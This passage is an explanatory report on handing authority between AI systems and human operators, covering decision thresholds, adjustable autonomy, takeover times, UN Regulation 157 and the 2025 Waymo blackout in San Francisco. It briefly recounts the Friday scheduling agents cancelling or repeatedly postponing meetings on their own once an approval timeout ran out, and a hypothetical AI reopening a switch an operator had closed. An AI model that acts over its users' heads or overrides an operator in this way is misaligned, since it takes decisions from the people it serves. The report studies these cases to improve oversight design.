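- *T* is the number of minutes the person needs to catch up.
- *h* is the chance that the person is wrong after those *T* minutes.
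- *L* is the loss from an error.
- *c* is the cost of each minute of delay.
- *s* is the fixed cost of switching, such as the other work that operators have to drop.

If the AI keeps the decision, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. If a person takes it, the expected loss from error is *h* × *L*, and the organisation also pays *c* × *T* for the delay and *s* for the switch. The person should take over when

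*p* × *L* > *h* × *L* + *c* × *T* + *s*.

Dividing both sides by *L* gives the threshold for *p*:

*p* > *h* + (*c* × *T* + *s*) / *L*.

Suppose an error adds 100 to the loss, each minute of delay adds 2, and switching adds 1. A practised team catches up in 2 minutes and is then wrong 10% of the time. Its expected loss is 10 + 4 + 1 = 15, so it should take over once *p* exceeds 0.15. An unpractised team needs 5 minutes and is wrong 30% of the time. Its expected loss is 30 + 10 + 1 = 41, so it should take over only once *p* exceeds 0.41.

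If the AI has a one in four chance of being wrong, handing over to the practised team cuts the expected loss from 25 to 15, but handing over to the unpractised team raises it to 41. Practice therefore affects which handovers are worth making as well as how smoothly they go. Two control rooms with the same AI and the same storm should set different triggers for handing over if one team has practised and the other has not.

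Accuracy accounts for 20 of the 26 points of difference between the teams here. Speed matters more when the situation is deteriorating quickly. If each minute of delay adds 20 to the loss instead of 2, the practised team's threshold rises to 0.51 and the unpractised team's to 1.31. No probability can exceed 1, so the unpractised team should never take over, even from an AI that is certain to be wrong. That organisation needs a safe state or tighter limits on the AI instead of relying on the team to intervene.

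Estimates of *h* have to come from people who are actually taking over. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025) notes that operators who resume control after automation fails can be slower or less accurate than if they had worked without automation throughout. An operator's record from before the AI arrived will therefore tend to underestimate *h*. *T* also has to be measured, and measured takeover times vary widely.

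### Estimating the chance that the AI is wrong

The team cannot read *p* directly from an alarm. Suppose the AI goes wrong in one hour out of every thousand, and an alarm catches 95% of those hours but also sounds in 1% of the hours when the AI is fine. Over 100,000 hours, the team would get 95 true alarms and 999 false ones, so the chance that the AI is wrong after an alarm is only about 9%. Even the practised team should not take over on that evidence alone.

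A second alarm of the same quality, with unrelated errors, would raise the chance to about 90%, and then either team should take over. If both alarms use the same faulty sensor, the chance stays at 9%, which is why the agreement problem that Vogl describes matters so much. The first alarm is better used to make someone look at the situation, which takes little effort and shortens *T* if a handover follows.

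### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats *T* as fixed, although people can choose how long to study the problem. With the numbers above, another minute of study is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of human error by more than two percentage points. The benefit also depends on what the operators can see. If they spend the minute looking at the AI's frozen map, they will probably repeat its mistake.

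Authority also tends to move for a period rather than for one decision. If catching up happens once and ten similar decisions follow, the losses from delay and switching are spread over all ten, and the thresholds fall to about 0.11 for the practised team and 0.31 for the unpractised one. So over a long emergency, slow catching up matters much less than poor decisions.

The rule includes only two options, but the AI could also switch to giving advice or enter a safe state. It treats errors by the AI and by a person as equally harmful, which is doubtful if one of them acts faster or takes actions that are harder to reverse. It also does not cover who ought to decide. An organisation may want a person to choose which district loses power even if the AI would make fewer mistakes. It can write that requirement into the authority table without giving it a numerical value.

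An unpractised team that followed the rule too literally would stay unpractised, because it would rarely take over and so would get little practice from real events. Its high threshold for taking over is a reason to rehearse, since otherwise it would have to accept the AI's errors indefinitely.

### Planning for nobody to answer

The simple rule also assumes that someone is there to take the decision. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) describe software assistants, called Fridays, that they gave to researchers at the University of Southern California. Each Friday could reschedule its user's meetings and had learned from the user's answers when to ask first. When it asked and got no reply, it waited indefinitely while colleagues sat in the meeting room.

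The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday made the decision itself. One Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the limit ran out. Another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, because its learned rule did not factor in the inconvenience to everyone else.

Their solution was a *transfer-of-control strategy*, a planned sequence of steps that covers what to do if each one fails. In their notation, H(5)A means the human has five minutes to decide before the agent does. D stands for an action that allows more time for the decision, such as telling the other attendees that the meeting will start late. Under HDA, the agent asks the human, postpones the meeting if no answer comes, and makes the decision itself if there is still no answer.

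To compare strategies, Scerri and colleagues calculate the expected value of each:

EU = ∫ P(t) × [EQ(t) − W(t)] dt.

Here P(t) is how likely a decision is to arrive at time *t*, EQ(t) is the expected quality of a decision made by whoever has control then, and W(t) is the accumulated cost of waiting. An action that allows more time for the decision lowers later waiting costs but has its own cost.

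In the earlier example, suppose the AI has a 30% chance of being wrong, so the expected loss from leaving the decision with it is 30. If the practised team answers, the loss is 15. If nobody answers and the AI decides after five minutes, the loss is 41, made up of 30 for the AI's possible error, 10 for the delay and 1 for the attempted switch. Calling the team is then worthwhile only if the chance of an answer is above 42%. If the AI can first drain the batteries, which adds a loss of 3 but means that waiting does no harm, the loss is 14 when the team answers and 34 when it doesn't. Calling is then worthwhile if the chance of an answer is above 20%.

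Scerri and colleagues also worked out when an agent should take a decision back from a person who hasn't replied. It should do so once the expected harm from waiting longer exceeds the benefit of the person's better judgment. If harm builds at a steady rate and a reply is equally likely in every minute, that moment never comes, because the expected harm and benefit of waiting longer are the same after an hour as they were at the start. Taking the decision back makes sense when harm builds faster over time, as it does on an overheating line, or when silence suggests that the person has left the room.

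Their analysis also explains why the five-minute limit failed. It worked for decisions that Friday could make about as well as its user, but did badly when the user's judgment was far better. Allowing more time for a reply was most valuable when the chance of getting one was moderate. Extra time helps less when a reply is very unlikely, because one probably won't come anyway, or when it is very likely, because one will probably come soon.

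The improved Fridays planned several steps ahead and ran for months, making thousands of choices about when to ask and when to act. They had to change strategy as users moved around, because people took about five minutes to answer at their desks and an hour on a handheld device. Some users wanted guarantees that certain decisions would always come to them, so the researchers let them set fixed limits on what Friday could do. The stakes were low, but AI agents that wait for approval face the same problem today. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* warns that escalation is ineffective when the person lacks the context, time or expertise to respond. A strategy should therefore count only informed answers, not approvals given out of habit.

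### The 2026 switching theorem

*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) presents a newer model of when to move authority during a sequence of decisions. The model works backwards from the final moment of a task to find which party should have control at each earlier moment. Its basic idea is close to the simple rule, in that authority passes to the human when the expected cost under AI control exceeds the cost under human control by more than the penalty for switching.

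The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The human and the AI share one objective, and exactly one of them has control at any time. The system responds linearly to control, the penalty grows with the square of the error, and both parties follow linear control rules. The designers know the penalty for each switch.

In the model, a human who has control keeps it until both parties agree to give it to the AI. When the AI has control, the human may override it without agreement, but the override happens only with some probability. That probability stands in for attention, trust and fatigue, and differs from the *p* in the simple rule. The less likely the human is to follow through, the larger the benefit must be to justify attempting an override.

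A second theorem gives the lowest override probability at which overriding without agreement can be the best choice. In the simplest case, this minimum is the human's switching cost divided by the sum of the human's and the AI's switching costs. If those are 0.3 for the human and 0.2 for the AI, the minimum is 0.6. Below the minimum, Banik and Hovakimyan suggest alerting the operator or making it easier to take over. They also read a consistently high override rate as a possible sign that people intervene too much, but it could equally mean that the AI is performing badly.

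The published conditions should be applied with care when the override probability is low. For example, if that probability is 0.3 and human control would save 0.4, the first theorem prescribes an agreed handover. But the two switching costs add up to 0.5, so leaving the AI in control would have a lower total cost according to the paper's own table. Engineers should compare the costs directly in such cases.

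Banik and Hovakimyan tested the method on a simulated drone descending to a set height. The method's average penalty was 40.5 (lower is better), 6% less than when the simulated human stayed in control throughout and 11% less than when the AI did. A strategy that switched whenever the drone's error crossed a single threshold did worst, at 55.3. Banik and Hovakimyan attribute this to unnecessary switching, but that strategy switched about half as often as the method they tested, so the timing of its switches is a more likely cause.

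The simulated task lasted three seconds, and the winning method moved authority 1.8 times on average. No real operator could take over and hand back at that pace. The "human" was a second control program with an assumed pattern of attention, so the test supports the mathematics of switching but is not evidence of how people behave.

### Why the threshold for return should be different

In the drone model, whoever has control should keep it within a certain range, where the benefit of moving authority is too small to outweigh the penalty for moving it. With an override probability of 0.7, the human should take over when that would save at least 0.43, but should give control back only when AI control would save at least 0.5.

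The simple rule gives the same result. Suppose returning authority adds a loss of 3, mostly from updating the AI's model of the grid. The practised team has already caught up, so it should return a decision when *h* × *L* exceeds *p* × *L* + 3, that is, when *p* falls below 0.07. It takes over when *p* rises above 0.15. The unpractised team takes over above 0.41 and returns authority below 0.27, when the AI is still wrong about a quarter of the time.

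With a single threshold, small fluctuations can cause repeated handovers, and their costs add up. If the estimate of *p* alternates between 0.14 and 0.16 every five minutes and authority moves each time it crosses 0.15, then in an hour the practised team would take over six times at a cost of 5 each and give back six times at a cost of 3 each. The total of 48 is nearly half the cost of the error the team is trying to avoid. With two thresholds, the team would take over once and keep authority.

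Designers have tended to neglect when authority should shift back. Feigh and colleagues observe that earlier work focused more on what starts a change than on how long it should last or what should end it, even though unexpected autopilot disengagements had caused aviation accidents. Vogl likewise calls for separate conditions for starting, continuing, withdrawing and overriding an intervention, so that a system does not react to every fluctuation.

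Evidence for restoring the AI's authority is also harder to get than evidence for removing it, because the AI's mistakes show up on the grid only while it is acting. If it is safe, the AI should keep recommending actions while the operators decide, so that they can compare its advice with what happens. Before anyone begins the procedure for restoring authority, an estimate of *p* based on those comparisons should stay below the lower threshold for a set period and through conditions like those that caused the failure, since good advice during a quiet hour after the storm would not show that the AI can handle another storm.

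## Checking that people have the time and numbers to take over

The simple rule for when a handover is worthwhile depends on *T*, the minutes a person needs to catch up. Researchers have measured a similar delay most thoroughly in drivers taking over from automation in cars. Their results help to check whether one person can take over in time, but are less useful for working out how many people an organisation needs when hundreds of handovers come at once, as happened to a robotaxi company in San Francisco in December 2025.

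### The time-budget test

A *time budget* compares the time available before harm with the time a person needs to take over. Someone or something has to detect the problem, and an alert has to reach the right person. That person then has to turn their attention to it, understand the situation, decide what to do and act. The handover is feasible only if

detection + alert + attention + understanding + decision + action + margin ≤ time before harm.

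The time people have to take over starts running when the dangerous condition begins, which may be long before any alarm. In the ice storm, the grid was in danger before the supervisor noticed the frozen readings.

Suppose an overloaded line in the control room will disconnect itself after eight minutes (480 seconds). The table applies the test to the practised and unpractised teams from the earlier example, which need two and five minutes respectively to catch up. The other times are invented.

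| Step | Practised team | Unpractised team |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the overload | 60 s | 60 s |
| Alert the operator | 10 s | 10 s |
| Operator stops other work | 20 s | 20 s |
| Understand the situation | 120 s | 300 s |
| Decide | 60 s | 60 s |
| Act, and wait for the action to take effect | 60 s | 60 s |
| Total | 330 s | 510 s |
| Left over | 150 s | −30 s |

The unpractised team is half a minute too slow. Better sensors that cut detection to 20 seconds would give it ten seconds to spare, which is too little to rely on. The practised team has 150 seconds to spare, but it would lose 100 of them if the operator were on the phone to a power station and took two minutes to break off.

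The steps overlap because people start to reach for the controls while they are still working out what is wrong, so adding up separately measured steps can overstate the total time. Adding up the slowest recorded time for each step overstates it further, unless something like fatigue slows all the steps together. It is safer to repeatedly time the whole handover, from the start of the condition until the action takes effect.

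### How long drivers take

Driving researchers usually define the time budget more narrowly, as the time from the car's request to the point where the automation reaches its limit. This leaves out detection, which happens before the request. They measure *takeover time* from the request, or from the appearance of a hazard, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies that reported 520 average takeover times. These averaged 2.72 seconds overall and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers holding a phone or tablet took 1.33 seconds longer than those who weren't. In a few studies, drivers responded about 1.4 seconds sooner to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual request.

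Practice also helped. Drivers took over one second faster the second time, a reduction of more than a third of the overall average takeover time. They repeated the takeover within the same experiment, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement would remain a month later.

These figures describe groups. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that individuals could have taken much longer and that collisions come from the slowest responses. In one experiment, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. Zhang and colleagues found that a log-normal curve, which is skewed, fits average takeover times best. If these drivers' times followed such a curve, a rough calculation suggests that about one in a hundred would need more than ten seconds.

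Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied non-emergency takeovers. They put 26 drivers in a simulator at 70 mph, sometimes while doing another task. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control, according to the engineering magazine Eureka. Those doing the other task took longer, and their times varied more. The researchers advised designers to consider the whole range of times as well as the average, according to the University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017).

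That advice is sound, but the driver who took 25.7 seconds may have seen no reason to hurry. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took 1.35 seconds longer when they had a larger time budget. In one of the experiments they cite, drivers with a 60-second countdown took almost 20 seconds on average. In another, drivers told to brake at a red stop sign did so in under a second. Measured takeover time therefore partly reflects how much time people think they have. Timed handovers in a control room have the same problem, because a relaxed drill will make people look slow and a rushed one may measure only how fast they can press a button.

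The driving results also miss much of the out-of-the-loop problem. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Zhang and colleagues couldn't test whether a long spell of automated driving slows people down, because many studies didn't report how long the car had been driving itself. The average takeover times are therefore likely to be too short for someone who has had nothing to do for three hours.

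### Touching the controls and driving well

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) reviewed 100 articles in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. They found that researchers often treat the moment a driver's hands return to the wheel as the moment the driver takes conscious control of the car, though the hands may return first. They count a takeover from the first deliberate input, which researchers usually identify as turning the wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake more than 10% of the way. The time drivers take to put their hands on the wheel varies little across situations, possibly because the movement is close to a reflex, so it is a poor measure of whether they understand the road.

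A deliberate input is only the start of manual driving. A driver who brakes two seconds after a takeover request may not yet have looked at the next lane. In an experiment by Gold and colleagues that the review cites, drivers given five seconds to take over did so after 2.1 seconds on average, and those given seven did so after 2.9. Drivers given little time tend to take over quickly but poorly, and even the seven-second group had a weak grasp of the situation.

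Liang and colleagues define the time budget as the predicted takeover time plus a buffer for steadying the car and completing the manoeuvre. To estimate the buffer, they subtracted measured takeover times from the budgets recommended in ten studies. On average, the takeover took 2.65 seconds and the buffer was 6.00 seconds, so drivers made their first input less than a third of the way through the recommended budget.

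Six seconds should not become a standard. In eight of the ten studies, researchers recommended a budget at least as long as the longest they had tested, so they might have recommended a longer one if they had tested longer ones. But in one experiment that compared buffers of three to six seconds, four seconds was enough to keep collisions within the set limit.

Drivers who receive a request to take over long before they can see a reason for it may take it for a false alarm, so more time isn't always better. In one study, a time budget of seven seconds suited speeds of 100 to 130 km/h but was too long at 80 km/h. Liang and colleagues favour budgets that adapt to the driver and the road. This requires predicting, before the request goes out, how long a particular driver will need. Sensors in the steering wheel and pedals are well tested for this, but measures of the driver's mental state are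 not.

Researchers also disagree about what a good takeover is. Liang and colleagues counted 38 indicators in use, some of which conflict. For example, braking hard keeps the car further from the obstacle ahead, so it scores well on an indicator of safety but badly on an indicator of comfort.

Likewise, a control room operator can log in to the manual switching panel within seconds, as a driver can put their hands on the wheel, but still need minutes to work out a sensible switching plan. A team that times its handovers should record both when the operator logs in and when they have a sensible plan, because the login time alone would make a slow recovery look fast.

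### What the car does if the driver does not respond

No time budget is long enough for every driver to take over, since some will be asleep or ill. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) addresses this in *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), its rules for automated lane keeping systems. These systems drive the car on motorway-type roads while the person in the driver's seat does something else.

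When the system is about to reach its limits, it issues a *transition demand*, a request for the driver to take over. If the limit is known in advance, as with a motorway exit, the system must issue the demand early enough to stop the car before that point. If the event is unexpected, it must do so as soon as it detects the event. The car keeps driving in the meantime, and any built-in screen the driver was using for something else switches off, according to an earlier UNECE amendment.

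If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car begins a *minimal risk manoeuvre*, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the demand. It may start at once if the car or the system has a severe failure. The car turns on its hazard lights and slows down, aiming to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared, until it stops or the driver takes control. Originally, the car had to stay in its lane during the manoeuvre. The version of the regulation adopted in 2022 added provisions for changing lanes and raised the top speed to 130 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations. The previous limit was 60 km/h.

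The higher speed limit makes the car's own time budget much harder to meet. At 60 km/h, a car that holds its speed for the ten-second takeover demand and then brakes at the target rate travels about 200 metres before it stops. At 130 km/h, it travels about 360 metres during the demand and another 160 while braking, for a total of 520 metres in 19 seconds. The full sequence therefore works only if the system has warning of its operating limit more than half a kilometre ahead. For hazards that appear closer than that, the system has to be able to brake or steer by itself.

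The regulation allows for drivers who exceed the ten-second time budget. A driver who took 25.7 seconds would take over a car that had already stopped. This is the best reason to give any automated system a safe state, because the organisation can then plan for typical people and rely on the safe state when someone is slower. This works only if stopping is safe, and a car stopped in a motorway lane is still a hazard to the traffic behind it.

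### The San Francisco blackout

Waymo runs robotaxis with nobody in the driver's seat. When the software can't determine what to do, it contacts remote assistance staff. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) reported to the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its vehicles were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 PM.

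Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. Sometimes the software first asks remote staff to confirm, and the car waits for the answer. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published three days later. The company says its cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours.

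At about 5 PM, confirmation requests rose well above their usual level. Answers slowed, and some cars waited at dark junctions for permission to cross. At about 5:55 PM, Waymo suspended its ride service and began parking cars or calling them back to its depots. It had already started recalling some at about 3 PM because its own buildings had lost power. Service resumed the next day except where the power was still out.

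Between noon and 11 PM, Waymo's fleet logged 1,593 stops in the affected area that met the regulator's definition, meaning they lasted two minutes or more and the car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and people retrieved the remaining vehicles by hand. Waymo cautions that not all of the stops happened at dark signals, since some came from congestion, erratic driving by others, or ordinary delays such as a crowded merge. It also says that only an expert review of each stop could show whether the car had needed help.

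This caveat is fair, and it means slow answers caused at most 1,593 long stops in the area. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported these stops as "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis", but only 829 cars were there, so many must have stopped more than once. The 96% is less reassuring than it sounds, because a car that blocked a street for half an hour and then drove away counts as resolved without retrieval.

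*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the city's fire, police and emergency departments, describes how the delays affected dispatchers. They called Waymo's line for emergency responders 31 times between about 3 PM and 8 PM and spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A city supervisor later cited a California rule that requires a response within 30 seconds.

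A stationary Waymo blocked an ambulance that had set out at 5:14 PM. City staff called the company at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another car blocked a fire engine on Grant Avenue. A dispatcher called about it at 5:43 and was still on hold ten minutes later. Meanwhile, Mayor Daniel Lurie had texted Waymo's co-chief executive about the same street, according to a San Francisco Chronicle article reprinted as Mass Transit's *CA* (2026).

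The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the Saturday before. The busiest period was from 6 PM to 8 PM, after Waymo had suspended its service. The first incident on the fire department's list was at about 2:20 PM, when a Waymo was in the way of crews arriving at the burning substation. That seems inconsistent with a trouble-free early afternoon, although the incident may have had nothing to do with dark signals. The city acknowledges that its records can't separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout, and says they undercount incidents because staff were busy with the emergency.

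Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The 7,000 crossings support his view because they suggest the cars could generally cross. But the requirement to wait for an answer was also part of the software, and managers left it in as the fleet grew.

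### What authority moved

The remote staff never took over the driving. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on letters from seven companies, remote assistants generally give guidance and approvals without controlling steering, braking or acceleration. Waymo told the senator that its software can reject their suggestions. In each confirmation request, a person could permit the car to proceed through the junction, but the car could still remain stopped.

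In Miller's vocabulary, the car's authority to cross a dark junction dropped from *full* to *approval* whenever the software's confidence fell too low. Handing over at that point is sensible for a single car. But if nobody answered, Waymo's cars kept waiting, as the first Friday assistants had. A transfer-of-control strategy would have included a next step, such as pulling over to the kerb after a minute.

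Waiting also kept the cars where stopping wasn't safe. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, has argued for years that the industry's definition of a minimal risk condition needs a lower limit. His *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* contrasts a system that keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition with one that pauses in an active lane. Some of the robotaxis were also blocking others, so each one that waited could leave more stuck.

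In early March 2026, a Waymo making a U-turn blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, and a police officer took over the driving. According to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators*, the officer scanned a code on the car to reach the company, got into the driver's seat after about 30 seconds, and needed nearly another minute to turn off the automated driving and move the car. Waymo said the whole episode lasted under three minutes. The handover worked, but too slowly for the ambulance crew, who had to look for another route.

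### Why a small shortfall becomes a long wait

Around the time of the Austin incident, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide for more than 3,000 vehicles, according to Axios. One person for every 43 cars may be enough on an ordinary day, when cars need help at different times for unrelated reasons, but a blackout causes hundreds of them to need help at once. A company could face the same problem if its AI agents all stop for approval when a tool they share breaks down.

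Waymo has not published its rates, so the ones here are invented to show how a backlog grows. Suppose 20 staff can each answer one request a minute, and cars send 30 a minute in total. The backlog grows by ten every minute. After 55 minutes, roughly the time between the surge and the suspension of service in San Francisco, 550 cars are waiting, and staff need 550 ÷ 20 = 27.5 minutes to reach the newest one.

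In general, if requests arrive at rate *a* and staff clear them at rate *b*, the newest request after *t* minutes of overload waits

(*a* − *b*) × *t* / *b*.

Each handover in this example takes one minute of work, so someone who checked a single request would conclude that there was ample time. The delay comes entirely from the number of requests, which is why an organisation has to test whether it has enough people separately from whether they have enough time.

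At these rates, a request made after only four minutes of overload waits two minutes, which is long enough to count as a stop under California's definition. If requests fall to 15 a minute after 55 minutes of overload, the staff reduce the backlog by only five a minute and need another 110 minutes to clear it. This slow recovery might help explain why the city received most of its reports after Waymo had suspended service, though the cars' journeys back to the depots through gridlocked streets would also help explain it.

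Queues form even before requests exceed the staff's capacity, because requests don't arrive evenly. If requests arrive at random and the work on each varies around a minute, twenty staff can handle about 20 a minute. The standard formula for call centres gives an average wait of about two seconds when 15 requests arrive a minute, and 45 seconds when 19 do.

### Four ways to shorten the queue

Hiring more people is the most obvious remedy. In the example, 30 staff would only just match the requests, so an organisation would want perhaps 35, and most of them would have little to do on a normal day. It could instead keep a reserve on call. If 20 more people started work half an hour into the surge, the longest wait would be ten minutes and the backlog would be gone after an hour. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy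 Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for backup remote operations. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood, who led a city hearing on the blackout in March 2026, also wanted Waymo to be able to expand its workforce greatly in emergencies, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

A reserve only helps if its members are trained and can get to their desks and connect during the emergency. The number of people needed also grows with the fleet. Waymo had just over 2,500 vehicles at the time of the blackout and 4,488 by November 2026. If the cars still requested confirmation as often, a similar blackout could now produce about three quarters more requests.

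*Triage* means answering the most urgent requests first. Suppose three of the 30 requests a minute come from cars that are blocking an ambulance, a fire engine or a bus. If staff always take those requests first, those cars wait almost no time. That leaves capacity for 17 of the other 27 requests each minute, and after 55 minutes the newest of these waits about 32 minutes instead of 27.5. That is a good trade, but the total backlog stays the same unless the cars that go first also free others behind them.

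Triage requires knowing which cars are in the way, and in San Francisco the people who knew this were waiting on hold. SFCTA reports that Waymo told the March hearing it was creating a triage system and giving its hotline staff more training. Smith suspects that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can make delays longer than a staff shortage alone would. Smith was speculating about Waymo, but the possibility is a reason to test how requests are sorted as well as whether there are enough staff.

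An early alarm gives managers time to try other remedies. Waymo says that it now has internal alerts for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. In the example, managers who respond after ten minutes face a backlog of 100 requests and a wait of five minutes, instead of 550 requests and 27.5 minutes. The alarm helps only if managers act on it, and suspending the service is a weak response because cars on their way to a depot still have to cross dark junctions.

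The remaining remedy is to make most of the cars' requests for help unnecessary. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests. Cars that meet dark traffic lights in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance," said Chinmay Jain, the company's director of product management, in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). If the setting removed 80% of requests in the example, six a minute would remain. Turning it on after ten minutes would release 80 of the 100 waiting cars immediately, and the staff could clear the other 20 in under two minutes.

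This is the only remedy in the example that reduces the number of handovers, and it does so by changing who has authority. "Regional blackout" becomes an operating state with its own row in the authority table, where the car's entry for crossing a dark junction returns to *full*. People still make a decision, but only once for the whole region, and engineers and managers do most of the thinking months earlier, when they settle what the cars may do in that state. The table should also name who can declare a blackout, what evidence they need and what ends the state.

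The change also concentrates risk, because a wrong regional setting affects every car at once, while a wrong approval from a remote assistant affects only one. The company therefore needs good evidence that the cars can cross safely without help, and the 7,000 crossings are weaker evidence than they seem. Some may have come after a remote assistant's confirmation, and the rest were probably at easier junctions, since the software asked for help when it was unsure.

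Some junctions are harder, most clearly those where police direct traffic by hand, and San Francisco had many of these during the blackout. In November 2026 Waymo recalled its whole fleet over two faults, one of which was that cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, in The Straits Times, reports that the recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who then became temporarily hidden from view. Neither report connects the recall to the blackout setting, but the fault suggests that the setting should cover only dark junctions, and that a car that detects an officer in the road should still request help.

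A regional setting also works only for the condition it names. Over the July 2026 holiday, gridlock in San Francisco left idling Waymos with flat batteries, and they blocked traffic for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). In November, several more stalled when heavy rain flooded the streets (Slashdot, 2026, *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded*). Permission to cross a dark junction doesn't help a car with a flat battery or a flooded road ahead. Those cars still need people, so the company has to have enough staff for the emergencies that no setting covers.

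## Carrying out the handover: what to say, show and confirm

Even when a control room has enough operators and enough time, the operators can waste that time finding out what the AI was doing. A good handover includes giving them that information as authority shifts and checking that they have understood it.

### The order of a handover

Suppose the AI in the ice storm could detect that its readings had frozen. At 15:53, when the first three substations stop updating, the operators should get a short warning that they may need to take over. This starts the handover before anyone has to make a decision, so one of them can end a phone call and look at the map. The warning needs a sound as well as text because, as the National Academies point out, a more transparent display helps only once someone is paying attention to it.

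By 16:00 a dozen substations have stopped updating and the AI should give up authority. The operator might receive this message:

> Rerouting and the batteries need to pass to you now, because 12 northern substations stopped updating between 15:53 and 15:59 and the AI has no reliable record of which of their switches are open. Line 14, measured at its southern end, is at 96% of its limit and rising by one point every three minutes. It will reach the limit at about 16:12, and switching takes a minute, so you have until 16:11 to decide. The Eastfield battery is discharging and will reach 40% charge at 16:25. The AI ordered switch 31 to open at 15:58 and has had no confirmation. Unit 2 at the river power station is shutting down. This cannot be undone, and the unit needs six hours to restart. You accept the handover by saying what you will do first and by when. The AI will then send no new orders,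 but will keep showing its live readings and answering questions until you release it.

The reason for the handover comes early because it affects which displays the operator can trust. An operator who knows the northern readings are frozen will ignore the green map. The trend matters as much as the level, since a line at 96% and falling needs no action. Switch 31 is on the list because an order can take effect after the authority to give it has moved, and an operator who didn't know about the order might plan a route through that switch.

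Asking the operator to name a first action and a deadline is a better check than an "accept" button, which people can press without reading anything. Until the operator answers, the AI should act only where it still has live readings. Afterwards it should stay available for questions, because people often don't know what they need to ask until they start work.

This order is a reasonable design, but nobody has tested all of it on handovers from AI to people. A NASA paper on electric aircraft, *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* (Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, 2025), still lists clear and timely communication between people and machines as a subject for research. The evidence for individual steps comes mostly from aviation and medicine.

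### When both act, or neither does

In the storm, an operator closed a switch and the AI opened it again, so both were acting. The opposite failure is that neither acts, for example because the AI has stopped but the operators think it is still rerouting. Pilots who share a cockpit can make both mistakes. According to Flying magazine, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) attributes some accidents to confusion over who had control of the aircraft.

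The FAA's remedy is a spoken exchange in three steps. AOPA's *Positive exchange of controls*, a tip from a US pilots' association, describes an instructor taking over from a student. The instructor says "I have the controls," the student answers "You have the controls," and the instructor repeats "I have the controls." The student may not hear the first line, so the answer lets the instructor know that the student heard it and has let go. The repetition lets the student know that the instructor heard the answer. The FAA recommends the exchange for flight training, and airlines typically have similar procedures, according to Aviation Safety magazine.

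The U.S. Navy's training manual *T-34C Contact* adds that pilots must say "controls" instead of "it" or "aircraft," and must not assume that a bump of the stick means a transfer of control. Both rules also apply in the control room. Saying "I have rerouting" is safer than "I've got it" when the AI might keep control of the batteries, and an operator who opens one switch by hand has not necessarily taken over all of them.

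An AI's reply is not enough to confirm a handover. A student who says "You have the controls" has usually let go of them, but an AI can generate the same words while its earlier orders are still queued. The confirmation on the operator's screen should therefore come from the switching system, after that system has stopped accepting the AI's orders.

### Trouble that automation hides

Automation can hide a developing problem by compensating for it, so people may get no early warning. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, give the example of an aircraft that loses lift on one side because of ice or engine trouble. The autopilot corrects for this without alerting the crew. The aircraft seems fine until the autopilot nears the limit of what it can correct, and the pilots then take over late and unprepared. Woods and Sarter call this a "bumpy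 transfer of control." Woods and Branlat, in *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail*, describe the general pattern, *decompensation*, in which a system uses up its capacity to adapt as disturbances mount.

The control room's batteries could hide a problem in the same way. Suppose the load on line 14 would grow by one megawatt every minute, but the AI offsets the growth with a battery that has 30 megawatt-hours to spare. The operators see a steady reading for an hour, until the battery runs out and the load suddenly jumps by 60 megawatts.

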